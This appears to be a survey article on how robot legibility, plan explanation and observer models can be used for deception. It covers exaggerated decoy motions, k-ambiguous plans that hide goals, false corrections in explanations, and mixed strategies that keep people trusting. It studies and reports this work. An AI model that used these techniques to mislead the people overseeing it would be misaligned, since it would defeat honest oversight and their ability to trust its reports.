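# How legible planning and explanation can be turned to deception by AI agents

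## What legible behavior and explanations are, and why both need a model of the observer

Legible behavior and plan explanation are methods from robotics and automated planning that help people understand what a machine is doing. A robot behaves legibly when it acts so that a person watching can tell early what it is trying to achieve. It explains its plan by correcting whatever mistaken belief makes the plan look odd to the person. To do either, the robot must estimate what the person believes and what they will conclude from what they see, and the same estimate can also help it deceive them.

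Much of the work on using these methods to deceive comes from the researchers who developed them. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, adapted legible motion so that a robot's movement hides its goal or suggests the wrong one. Anagha Kulkarni, Siddharth Srivastava and Subbarao Kambhampati worked out plans that hide a goal, and Tathagata Chakraborti and Kambhampati studied explanations that contain lies.

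### The agent, the planner and the person watching

In the basic setting, an agent has a goal, a planner picks the agent's actions, and a person watches without knowing the goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the standard form, in which the planner works from a model that specifies the facts that can be true or false, the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs, the starting state, and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost.

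The person has no access to this. She has a mental model, meaning her own beliefs about the robot's abilities, goals and surroundings. These beliefs may be outdated or wrong, and they may lead her to expect plans the robot could not carry out. The robot has no access to her beliefs either, so it works with an estimate. Its observer model contains that estimate, along with what she can see of its behavior and what she will infer from it.

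An agent would have nothing to explain to an observer who shared its model and reasoned as well as it did. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) traces the need for explanations to differences between the agent's model and the observer's, and to the limits of human reasoning. Most of the methods below address the differences between models and assume that the observer's reasoning has no such limits.

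### Predictable motion and legible motion

A robot hand is reaching for the right one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. An observer who already knows this will expect the hand to move more or less straight there, and if it does, its motion is predictable. Someone who doesn't know the goal will find it harder to infer from that motion, because straight paths to the two bottles look much alike at first. If the hand swings out to the right first, she can tell almost at once which bottle it is reaching for, so the motion is legible, even though the path is longer and a little strange.

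Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished the two properties, and their experiments supported the prediction that they can conflict. A robot that moves as expected may therefore not make its intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain that the properties conflict because they rely on opposite inferences. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, while legible motion lets an observer infer the goal from the motion.

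For the first inference, they assume that people expect efficiency. They measure how inefficient each path is, for example by its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the most efficient one. For the second, the robot estimates how probable each goal looks to the person from the part of the path she has seen, using a formula that compares how efficient that partial path would be for each goal. A path is more legible if she would pick the right goal sooner and more confidently.

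This is enough for a robot to grade a path it already has. To produce a legible path, it starts with an ordinary one and adjusts it step by step so that the true goal looks more and more probable. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this as a move from being able to tell what a person believes to "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". In their work, "this" is the object the hand is really reaching for, but the same words could also describe making a person believe in a false target.

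Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, the robot's hand often had to depart from the expected path to show its goal, but when it strayed too far, people became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing. The researchers therefore restricted the optimization to paths that stay reasonably predictable. The observer model is reliable only for behavior close to what people expect, which presumably constrains a deceptive robot as well.

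(The planning literature uses one of these words differently. For Sreedharan and colleagues, behavior is predictable when its first steps leave few possible ways of completing the plan.)

### Explicable plans and corrections to the map

People probably expect a reaching hand to follow a roughly straight path, but their expectations of a plan with many separate actions are harder to guess. A plan that is sensible given what the robot knows can look foolish to someone who knows less. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) uses a search-and-rescue scenario, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form with made-up numbers.

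A robot works inside a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on a map made before the damage. The map shows a corridor that takes 4 minutes and a detour that takes 7. Rubble now blocks the corridor and would take the robot another 10 minutes to clear, but only the robot has this information. Its best plan is the detour, which on the commander's map appears to waste 3 minutes for no reason.

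The robot can clear the rubble and come through the corridor. This takes 14 minutes instead of 7, but the commander expects this route. A plan is explicable when it matches, or comes close to, the plan a person expects based on her mental model, even if the robot has a better one.

Or the robot can take the detour and tell her that rubble blocks the corridor. Once she adds the rubble to her map, the detour is the best route on her map too. This is model reconciliation, which *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed as an account of plan explanation. Earlier planners had mostly explained their decisions in terms of their own model, which is of limited use to a person whose model differs.

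They define an explanation as a set of single changes to the person's model. It is complete if no plan is better than the robot's in the changed model. The minimal explanation is the smallest complete set of true corrections. To find it, a program starts from the estimated mental model, tries changes one at a time and in combination, works out the best plan after each, and stops when the robot's plan is optimal. This assumes that the robot has the person's mental model in usable form and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Neither assumption is very realistic, and the researchers acknowledge this about the first.

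The method leaves out facts the observer doesn't need. If a wall has also collapsed in another wing, the commander can see that the detour makes sense without hearing about that wall. Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar example with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. The person in the example doesn't know about either requirement, or that tucking the arm lowers the robot's torso. The robot explains only that driving requires a tucked arm, because that correction is enough to make the plan look optimal.

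The robot can also weigh the two approaches against each other. In Chakraborti and colleagues' trade-off, it picks the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

where α sets how much the robot's extra effort counts. In the corridor example the detour scores 1, for one correction and no extra cost. Clearing the rubble scores 7α. So the robot clears the rubble only if α is below one seventh.

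In their demonstration with a Fetch robot, even the route closest to the commander's expectations needed one correction, because she was counting on a passage that no longer existed. The robot's best route needed three. In the plans they showed participants in a user study, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average, while the explicable plans cost 16 and needed none.

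A robot can sometimes correct a person's belief through an action instead of an explanation. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a robot opens a door on its route, so it doesn't need to explain the door's state separately. It still has to tell the person about a blocked path elsewhere.

A later study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested whether people accept such corrections. In it, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. They earned points for judging correctly whether the robot's plan was optimal, and incurred a small penalty whenever they asked for an explanation. Those who asked for corrections mostly judged the plan correctly afterward, and a majority of players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

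In a companion study, the researchers reversed the roles and asked people to explain plans to a teammate with a faulty map. Most of the twelve people who could say as much as they liked described every difference between the maps. Most of the ten told to use as little information as possible gave minimal explanations. So the method is fairly close to what people do when they have to be brief.

But every correction in the commander study agreed with the robot's actual map, and the players had no other view of the building. The result is decent evidence that people can use map corrections and will act on them, though it doesn't show that they would notice a false one. That makes the increase in trust a little worrying.

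### What keeps the methods honest

In the bottle example, this honesty comes from the choice of which goal to convey, and none of it comes from the observer model. The robot adjusts its path to make one goal look probable. If the designer sets that goal to the left bottle, the robot's hand swings out to the left before it grasps the bottle on the right. The estimate of what the person will infer from a given path stays the same. The left bottle is then a decoy goal, one that the robot does not have but makes seem likely.

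A rule about which changes the search may try keeps explanations honest. The search may add something to the person's model only if the robot's own model contains it, and remove something only if the robot's model lacks it. Chakraborti and colleagues state this as a condition on every change, separate from the requirement that the plan be optimal.

The corridor example shows how much depends on that rule. Suppose that the corridor is clear after all, and the robot takes the detour to photograph a room that the commander doesn't know it is interested in. If it tells her that rubble blocks the corridor, the detour becomes the best route on her map, just as before. The message passes the test of optimality, and only the rule about true corrections excludes it. (True means true according to the robot's own model. A robot with a faulty sensor can keep the rule and still send the commander a wrong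 correction.)

Explicable plans are a less clear case. A robot that clears the rubble states nothing false and pursues the goal that the commander gave it. But if she sees only that it arrived by the expected route, she may keep believing that the corridor was open all along, because the plan accommodates her mistake without correcting it.

Sreedharan and colleagues write mainly about cooperation in their book, but they point out that an agent can use the same mental models for obfuscation, deception and lies.

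### Three ways to mislead

A robot can mislead a person by causing a false belief, by keeping her uncertain, or by stating a falsehood. A method or safeguard that deals with one of these may do nothing about the others.

A hand that swings toward the left bottle makes the person falsely confident of the wrong goal. If the hand instead stays midway between the bottles for as long as possible, she is only uncertain. She may never believe anything false, and may know that she can't tell which bottle is the goal. This is obfuscation, and one precise form of it is a k-ambiguous plan, which leaves at least k goals possible. Dragan and colleagues take a similar distinction from the literature on human deception, between strategies that "show the false" and strategies that "hide the truth". They count both as deception, although their formal definition, motion that tricks the observer into believing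 that the robot is not moving toward its actual goal, fits the first better.

Both of these work through actual behavior. The hand does go left, but the person draws the wrong conclusion from it. By contrast, a robot that reports rubble in a clear corridor makes a false statement, which someone with access to its map could check. Such a statement is usually also meant to cause a false belief, so the categories overlap, but whether the robot asserted something false is a separate question from what the person ended up believing.

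### Earlier work on when a robot should deceive

Research on robot deception predates this work. In *Robot Deception* (2009), Wagner and Arkin asked how a robot could recognize situations that call for deception. They answered that the robot's outcome must depend heavily on what the other party does, and the two parties' interests must conflict. They develop this answer further in *Acting Deceptively*. Their running example is a robot that hides from attackers at a military base and leaves muddy tracks toward a corridor where it isn't hiding.

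Of the 1,000 randomly generated situations used to test the rule, 19.1 percent met both conditions, and a simulated robot that deceived in those cases did significantly better overall. The simulation fixed in advance how often the deception would succeed, so it measures the benefit of successful deception but provides little evidence about whether a person would be deceived.

Wagner and Arkin also hold that a robot needs a model of whoever it is trying to deceive. But they began with conflict and asked when deception is worthwhile, whereas the work on deceptive motion, hidden plans and false explanations began with methods for communicating clearly and changed what those methods convey.

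## Robot motion that misleads people about its goal

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, used the observer model from the work on legible motion to plan deceptive paths. They also studied how people would make a robot deceive someone, and what people think of a robot that has deceived them. Their 2015 article added a study of a robot that repeatedly tries to deceive the same person.

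### How the robot predicts what an observer will infer

For each goal it might have, the robot works out the length of the whole trip, counting both the path it has already covered and the best way to finish. It compares this with the best direct path from the start. The more the trip exceeds the direct path, the less probable the goal looks to an observer who expects efficiency. Dragan and colleagues use the formula

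P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(position, G)) / exp(−V(start, G))

C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from a given place to goal G. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G before the robot moved, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The researchers used a cost based on squared speed, but this example uses path length because it is easier to follow. Suppose two bottles each stand 10 units from the robot's hand, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be the robot's goal. The robot's goal is the bottle on the right. It moves its hand 5 units straight toward the bottle on the left, which is now 5 units away, while the one on the right is 7 units away.

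For the left bottle, the trip is 5 + 5 = 10 units, the same as the direct path, so its weight is exp(0), or 1. For the right bottle, the trip is 5 + 7 = 12 units, 2 units longer than the direct path, so its weight is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The true goal's probability is therefore 0.135 / 1.135, or about 12 percent. If the hand had made the mirror-image movement toward the right bottle, that probability would be 88 percent.

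The 5 units already traveled count equally for both bottles, so they cancel out. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) note in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that the prediction in their closely related model depends only on where the robot started and where it is now. If the hand wandered around the table for a minute before reaching the same spot, the prediction would still be 12 percent, although a real observer would probably have concluded by then that the robot was malfunctioning.

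This is one reason Dragan and Srinivasa had to limit exaggeration. In her doctoral thesis, Dragan (2015) shows that with two goals and no such limit, the legible-motion program can push the path outward indefinitely, because every step away from the other goal improves the score.

The result also depends on how efficient the observer thinks the robot is, which Savas and colleagues make an explicit parameter. If the observer in the example gave extra distance only a tenth of the weight, she would assign the true goal a probability of 45 percent instead of 12. This kind of deception works only on people who think the robot is fairly competent. An observer who expects the robot to move more or less at random learns nothing from its path, so the path can't mislead her, and Savas and colleagues' program then plans a shortest path to the goal.

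### Exaggerating, switching and staying ambiguous

Legible motion maximizes the probability an observer assigns to the true goal along the path, and deceptive motion minimizes it. A robot can mislead an observer in several ways, and Dragan and colleagues looked to people for strategies. They asked six novices and a senior animation designer to each draw deceptive paths for 11 arrangements of goals. The paths were for a disc on a screen, which could deceive only by how it moved. The researchers then wrote an objective for each of the main strategies.

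| Strategy | What the robot does over the whole path | Share of novices' drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | Maximizes P(decoy goal) | 67% |
| Switching | Maximizes P(decoy goal) and P(true goal) by turns | 14% |
| Ambiguous | Minimizes the difference between P(true goal) and P(other goal) | About 5% |

(These shares are for the nine arrangements with two goals. In another 7 percent of the drawings, the disc went to the decoy goal without exaggerating and then on to the true one.)

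When there are only two possible goals, their probabilities add up to 1, so maximizing the decoy goal's probability also minimizes the true goal's. Dragan's thesis describes exaggeration in this case as "equivalent to minimizing Legibility". With three or more goals, the robot also has to choose a decoy, and some decoys allow more convincing paths than others. The researchers left open how to find the best decoy quickly.

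When the researchers asked for an ordinary path, everyone drew a straight line, so the assumption about efficiency is reasonable, at least for a disc on a screen. The deceptive paths people drew were more inventive than the model's. Most of the exaggerated paths went over the top of the decoy goal, and many circled it first, which some of the novices described as hovering. The animator moved the disc sideways until it lined up with the decoy goal, then moved it toward the decoy and turned only when it had almost arrived.

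The program can't produce either of these. Its step-by-step adjustments keep the path smooth, which rules out abrupt turns. It also has no strategy for timing, whereas most of the people who drew the paths wanted the robot to dart to its goal at the end, and others thought slow movement would make it look undecided.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses the same formula for several observers at once. The planner gives each observer a number from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly) and looks for a path that is legible to the friendly observers and misleading to the hostile ones. With a hostile observer, the robot can exaggerate its motion toward a decoy goal or stay out of sight.

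A path's illegibility score is defined as 1 minus its legibility score. If a fully friendly and a fully hostile observer both watch the whole path, the path's legibility to the first and its illegibility to the second always add up to 1, whatever the robot does. To do better, the robot has to use differences in what each observer can see, for example by signaling its goal where only the friendly one is looking. Whether the robot is honest is then set separately for each observer.

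### Whether people fall for it

Dragan and colleagues tested the paths online, mostly with short videos of the disc that stopped partway. Each person saw one clip, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. In the first test, with 234 people, the researchers compared a straight path with three exaggerated ones, one each from a novice, the animator and the program. All three led to far more wrong guesses than the straight path.

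The program misled viewers about as well as the animator did. Its smooth path revealed the goal somewhat sooner, and at the last stopping point 65 percent of viewers guessed the goal correctly. The novice's hovering path misled viewers best at that point, using a strategy the program didn't find.

In a test with 313 people, exaggerating caused the most wrong guesses, followed by staying ambiguous and then switching. The model predicts that exaggeration will mislead people most, because only exaggeration keeps the true goal's probability low for the whole path. An ambiguous path keeps it near one half, and a switching path raises it every time the robot turns toward the true goal.

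The ambiguous path left many viewers unsure of the disc's goal, as the researchers intended. Surprisingly, a large number were instead very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, even though it was moving straight up the middle. A robot that tries only to keep people uncertain may therefore give some of them false beliefs.

The method also worked on a robot arm with seven joints, which 120 people judged online. The reasoning of people who guessed wrong often matched the model's assumptions. One commented that the first movement to the left "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot reaching for the other bottle. When the robot turned toward its real target, some viewers kept their guess and decided the arm was only adjusting its angle. In a companion study, six people made deceptive reaches with their own arms, and three exaggerated their movement toward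 the wrong object much as the robot had.

These were simple scenes, and later tests suggest that the 2015 method does worse in complicated ones. Savas and colleagues compared it with their own planner on a grid with walls, with 320 participants. The 2015 method's exaggerated paths revealed the true goal after a quarter of the route. Their planner's paths still misled people at the halfway point and caused about twice as many wrong guesses overall.

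This is probably because the 2015 method improves a path through small changes and can get stuck on one that is only better than similar paths, whereas Savas and colleagues' method finds the best path overall. In their second test, with four possible goals and 240 people, the two methods were about equally good at making people's first guesses wrong. But when people also named a second most likely goal, the newer method was clearly better at keeping the true goal out of both answers.

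### What people think of the robot afterward

To find out how deception affects people's opinion of a robot, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against the robot arm. The arm reached for one of two bottles, and the player had to guess which one and grab it first. The arm moved predictably in two practice rounds and then deceptively in the round that counted. Players rated the robot before and after that round.

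Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, one of whom said "it had to stretch its arm out". The robot had in fact chosen the movement by predicting what people watching it would infer.

The players' trust in the robot fell, and they rated it a better adversary. Both changes remained significant after the researchers corrected for having tested several ratings at once. The robot also seemed more engaging, but that result did not survive the correction. Its rating for intelligence rose by 0.75 on a seven-point scale, which was not significant even before it. (The article's closing discussion nevertheless lists engagement and intelligence among the significant increases.)

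Trust seemed to fall further among players who thought the deception was intentional, but the researchers treat this as very preliminary because the groups had only seven and five players. One player trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fair but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

Twelve people is a small sample, and nobody played the final round against a robot that moved honestly. Some of the drop in trust might have come from losing, or just from seeing the robot do something unexpected.

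*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study of a different kind of trick. A robot arm teased people as street vendors do, pulling an imitation ice cream cone away several times before handing it over. In data from 90 people, each of whom also received the cone without teasing, enjoyment and engagement were higher with the tricks, but trust and sense of safety were lower.

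This is further evidence that trust dropped, and it suggests that the rise in engagement in the bottle game was also real. But Kim and colleagues studied teasing, which people notice within seconds and which always ends with them getting the cone. If a robot successfully hides its goal, people may have nothing to react to.

### Deceiving the same person again

Exaggeration works best once, but it has an obvious weakness when there are only two goals. If the robot always moves toward the wrong bottle at first, a person who notices this can simply pick the other one. The robot has then told her its goal as clearly as if its motion were legible. (With three or more goals, she could rule out only the one it seemed to be heading for.)

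Dragan and colleagues treat the repeated case as a zero-sum game. In each round, the robot moves as if toward either the true goal or the decoy, and the person either trusts the movement or assumes the other goal is the true one. The person wins a point if they guess correctly, and otherwise the robot does.

If the robot deceives in 70 percent of rounds, a person who always assumes the opposite of what its motion suggests will be right 70 percent of the time. If it deceives in only 30 percent, a person who always trusts it will do just as well. The robot can keep both approaches from beating a coin toss only by deceiving in half the rounds, in an order the person can't predict. This even mix is optimal in the sense that it gives the robot the best result it can guarantee against a player who has worked out its strategy. Against someone who always trusts it, the robot would do better to deceive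 every time.

They then tested this with 51 people over six rounds. Everyone guessed the goal halfway through each path and then saw where the disc ended up. One group saw exaggerated paths every time, and another saw ambiguous paths. For the third group, the robot exaggerated in the first round, when nobody had reason to expect it, and then followed the even mix.

Exaggeration fooled everybody in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, exaggeration had become much less effective, and the ambiguous path did significantly better. Over all six rounds, the two did not differ significantly, and the mixed strategy beat both.

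The mixed strategy did better than the guaranteed rate of one half because people kept trusting the robot. By chance, the robot's movements were deceptive in four of the six rounds, so a player who believed every movement would have been wrong two-thirds of the time. The two honest rounds seem to have maintained that trust. The researchers expect people to adjust eventually, so that over a long series mixing would work no better than staying ambiguous, but six rounds were too few to show this.

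A robot's past honest movements are weak evidence that its next movement will be honest, because legible motion can be part of a deceptive strategy. A person who checks only whether the robot is sometimes straightforward will not detect the deception.

### Why the researchers built it, and what they concluded

Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that robot deception has obvious military uses, but they are mostly interested in its uses in play and sport. Deception can make games against a robot more engaging, and feints are part of squash, soccer and rugby. They also mention physical therapy, where a machine might trick patients into exerting more force than they think they are.

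The article concludes that deception can damage trust even when the robot follows the rules, and that some people explain it away because they don't believe a robot could deceive them deliberately. Loss of trust can discourage deception only if people recognize it, and nearly half of the players in the bottle game did not think the robot was deceiving them on purpose. The article discusses ethical concerns from earlier work but proposes no rule about when a robot may move deceptively.

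The same model could also help protect people by measuring accidental deception. An arm that reaches around an obstacle may pass close to the wrong bottle and unintentionally mislead someone watching. Before moving, the robot could calculate the probability an observer would assign to its true goal along the planned path, find the point where it drops to 12 percent, and choose another path.

There is some evidence that people run into this problem. In an earlier experiment in Dragan's thesis, 18 people worked alongside a robot reaching for cups. One participant said the robot "tricked me" when it used motion planned without regard to the person watching. But some people also complained that the robot's predictable motion went toward the wrong cup at first, though it had not.

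The formula would miss these last complaints. A robot on the most efficient path to its goal shows no inefficiency that would count against that goal, so if the observer starts with no preference, no other goal can look more probable. Dragan and colleagues proposed the measurement but did not test it, so it is unclear how much of the motion people find deceptive it would detect.

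## Plans that hide a goal or confirm a false belief

The people who watched Dragan and colleagues' robot saw every movement it made and only had to interpret them. Other observers get much less information. An informant at a port, for example, may report that a ship took on a crate without knowing which one. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) showed how an agent can use such gaps to hide its goal, or choose actions that reveal the goal despite them.

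They present hiding as a way to protect privacy. People use AI systems to plan their daily activities, and an outsider may obtain those systems' logs. In one attack they cite, an eavesdropper works out a password from the pauses between keystrokes. Their other examples include military missions and a secret recipe. But the method works the same way for any observer, and in their demonstration the robot hides an ingredient from the person it is cooking with.

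### What the observer can rule out

The observer in this framework knows the starting state, what each action does, and which goals the agent might have. She doesn't know which goal is real, and she doesn't see the actions themselves. Each action gives her an observation, but different actions can produce the same one. After each observation, she considers every action the agent could have taken from every state she thought possible, and her new belief is the set of resulting states that fit the observation.

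The port example comes from the version of the paper that Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati published in 2019. In simplified form, the port starts with a single red crate. The agent has to load it onto a ship and take delivery of new cargo, which might include a blue or a green crate. The observer learns only that something was loaded and that cargo arrived. If the agent loads first, she knows the crate was red, because there was no other. If it takes delivery first, the loaded crate could be any of the three. The two plans are equally efficient and differ only in the order of their actions.

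A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the agent's goal and at least k of the candidate goals remain possible in the observer's final belief. It is j-legible if at most j remain possible. With three candidate goals, one for each color, taking delivery first is 3-ambiguous and loading first is 1-legible.

The agent's actual state always fits the observations, so an observer who reasons correctly never rules out the real goal.

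The definitions cover only the observer's final belief, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that she receives the observations after the plan is over. A j-legible plan may therefore leave her unsure of the goal until the last action, whereas legible motion is supposed to reveal the goal early.

### One search for hiding and revealing

The planner builds sequences of actions and, for each one, tracks the state the agent would really be in and the belief the observer would have. At each step, it takes the most promising sequence, adds an action, works out what the observer would see, and updates the state and the belief.

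Two parts of this search determine whether the result hides or reveals the goal, and one is the stopping condition. To hide the goal, the search continues until the agent has reached it and k − 1 chosen decoy goals are also possible in the observer's belief. To reveal it, the search continues until the agent has reached it and at most j − 1 other goals are possible.

The other part is the heuristic, a score that estimates how far a sequence is from passing the test. Lower scores are better:

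Hiding: d(real goal) + d(decoy goals)

Revealing: d(real goal) + d(goals that may stay possible) − d(goals to rule out)

Here d is the estimated distance to a goal, measured from the agent's actual state for the real goal and from the observer's belief for the others. The minus sign makes the search favor actions that move her belief away from the goals it is meant to rule out. Without the minus sign, the search favors actions that move her belief closer to decoy goals.

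In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' examples, a robot hand rearranges four blocks, and the observer can't tell which block it is holding. The real goal is to put block A on block B, which takes six actions. The 3-ambiguous plan starts with the same six actions. The hand then picks up C and puts it down, picks up D and puts it down, and finally stacks C on D. These last six actions serve only to make the observations fit the two decoy goals as well.

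Kulkarni and colleagues tested the planner on 35 problems from three standard planning domains. They set j to 3 and k to 5, so a plan that hid the goal had to leave all five candidate goals possible.

| Domain | Hiding: average time | Hiding: observations | Revealing: average time | Revealing: observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 32 s | 9.3 | 204 s | 6.9 |
| Storage | 38 s | 7.8 | 14 s | 5.3 |
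| Gripper | 56 s | 6.9 | 383 s | 6.8 |

Plans that hid the goal had more actions on average because they included time-wasting steps like those in the example. But plans that revealed the goal took longer to compute in two of the three domains, and four problems had no legible plan. The researchers explain that it is hard to show an observer a goal without telling her directly. If the sensors are coarse, she starts out uncertain, and the agent has to find actions that remove the uncertainty. Computing times varied a lot between problems, so the average times are only a rough comparison.

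### Hiding the sugar

Kulkarni and colleagues also demonstrated both kinds of plan on a Fetch robot, with k = 2 and j = 1. The robot's goal was to add sugar to a cup, and the other candidate goal was to add salt. The robot's table held a labeled salt container and an unlabeled sugar container. A labeled sugar container stood on a second table.

The robot revealed its goal by asking the person to pass the labeled sugar and then pouring it. It hid the goal by asking the person to stir, to distract them, and then pouring from the unlabeled container. In the planner's model, a distracted person notices only that the robot picked up and poured some ingredient.

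The researchers built that assumption into the model and did not measure whether people were deceived. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such plans, but a person might still look up while stirring.

The request to stir also goes further than the port example because it changes how much the person sees. Kulkarni and colleagues' framework even allows "pretend" actions, which produce the observation of an action the agent hasn't taken. An observer who didn't know about them could form a false belief.

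### Telling a friend but not an enemy

A soccer player may want to mislead an opponent and signal to a teammate with the same movement. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) extended the framework to such cases. The agent needs the two observers to see different things, as in Yammanuru and colleagues' work on motion.

In their main example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, and each of the six pairs is a possible goal. Two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. A friendly observer can look up barcodes that show which factory a package came from, but an adversary can't tell the packages apart.

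If the truck takes both packages from factory A, the friend knows exactly which two it has, because there were only two there. The adversary still can't rule out any of the six possible pairs. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possibilities, since either package at A could be paired with either one at B.

The researchers score a plan by

(goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the friend) / (number of candidate goals − 1)

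Taking both packages from factory A scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, the maximum. Taking one from each factory scores (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. But the truck can't always choose the higher-scoring plan, because its real goal may be to deliver one package from each factory.

The example is unusually favorable. In tests on three standard domains with five candidate goals, average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, which means the adversary had only about one to one and a half more possible goals than the friend.

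The method guarantees that if a plan leaves the adversary with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j, the adversary can identify the real goal with a probability of at most 1/k, and the friend with a probability of at least 1/j. With k = 5, for example, the adversary would be right at most 20 percent of the time.

This assumes that the agent knows what both observers can sense, that all the goals are equally likely, and that both observers are perfectly rational. In practice, a camera that the agent doesn't know about could rule out most of the decoys. An adversary who is already 90 percent sure of the real goal will remain fairly sure if the plan only leaves other goals possible. And people don't always stay uncertain when they should. Dragan and colleagues found that some viewers of an ambiguous path were confident that they knew its goal.

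The possible goals must also remain equally likely after the observer has seen the plan. The method counts the goals that are possible but does not account for how sensible the plan would be for each. An observer who expects efficiency would favor the goal for which the agent seems to have wasted the least effort, so she might guess correctly with probability above 1/k.

Better sensors are the most direct defense. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that hiding a goal becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as observations become more detailed. Software that infers goals from behavior would probably help less, because the observations fit a valid plan for every goal not yet ruled out.

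### An adversary who can rerun the planner

In 2018, Kulkarni and colleagues stated another limit of their basic method, which works only if the observer can't inspect how the agent computed its plan. An adversary with a copy of the planner and a record of the observations can run the planner once for each candidate goal and compare the results with the record. If only one run matches, she has found the real goal, even though the observations alone fit k goals.

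They suggested adding random noise to the heuristic. A survey of the field, *Explicability?* (2018), sets a stricter standard, under which a planner is secure if it produces the same observations whichever goal is real.

The 2019 version by Kulkarni and colleagues deals with the problem by first planning for a goal that may not be the real one. The planner takes the real goal and k − 1 others chosen at random, then picks one of these k goals at random. It makes a plan for that goal and keeps only the observations the plan would produce. It then looks for a plan that produces the same observations but achieves the real goal, and the agent carries out that plan.

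An adversary who reruns the planner can now learn at most which goal the planner picked, and that goal has a 1 in k chance of being the real one. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that this holds even if she has unlimited computing power and knows about the random choice, provided the goals are independent.

That guarantee covers a single plan. If the agent pursued the same goal every week with newly chosen decoys, the real goal would be among the possible goals every time, while most of the decoys would not. An adversary who kept records could eventually identify the real goal.

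Some later work still assumes a less suspicious observer. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) discusses hiding a goal from an observer who sees only part of what happens, and calculates her belief assuming she doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her.

### Simulating a false goal

An agent can also make the observer believe in a decoy goal. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) calls this simulation, and calls hiding the real goal dissimulation. It studies how an agent traveling along a path can keep the observer from identifying its destination for as long as possible.

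If the observer can see the whole path, the deception has to end before the agent arrives. Each destination is surrounded by an area in which it looks like the most likely one, so the observer can guess correctly once the agent enters the area around its real destination. Masters and Sardina therefore rank paths by how much of the journey is complete at the "last deceptive point". With a k-ambiguous plan, the observer may still be uncertain after the agent has achieved its goal. Unlike simulation, though, such a plan requires an observer with limited sensors.

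In one of their strategies, the agent goes to a decoy first and then to its real destination. If there are several decoys, it goes to the one nearest the real destination. Savas and colleagues included this strategy in the two user studies of their own planner. In the first study, which had a single decoy far from the real destination, the strategy still misled people halfway along the path and did much better than a shortest path.

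The second study had three decoys, and the decoy nearest the real goal was on a shortest path to that goal. The strategy therefore produced an ordinary shortest path and misled people significantly less often than Savas and colleagues' planner. Visiting a decoy misleads people only if it makes the agent's route longer.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, has since extended deceptive planning methods beyond navigation to planning problems in general.

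### Confirming what a person already believes

A plan can also mislead someone when the agent has no decoy and isn't trying to hide anything. For example, the rescue robot clears the rubble, and the commander goes on trusting her outdated map.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to describe this, which the same researchers developed further in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021). In their account, a person considers several models of the agent and updates their probabilities as she watches it. She also allows for the possibility that all of these models are wrong. The researchers represent that possibility as an agent that acts at random, so surprising behavior makes the possibility more probable.

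Behavior is explicable if it keeps that last probability low, and legible if it makes the truth about the agent more probable. It is deceptive to the extent that it makes the agent's true model improbable, and obfuscating if it spreads probability more evenly over the models.

Some made-up numbers show how an explicable plan can confirm a mistake. Suppose the commander is 90 percent sure that her model of the robot, including the map, is right. If it is right, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the robot will use the corridor. If it is wrong, she thinks either route is equally likely. When the robot comes through the corridor, the probability she gives her model becomes

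(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.94

So she is now more confident in a wrong map. If the robot had taken the detour, the probability would have dropped to 64 percent, and she might have asked what was going on.

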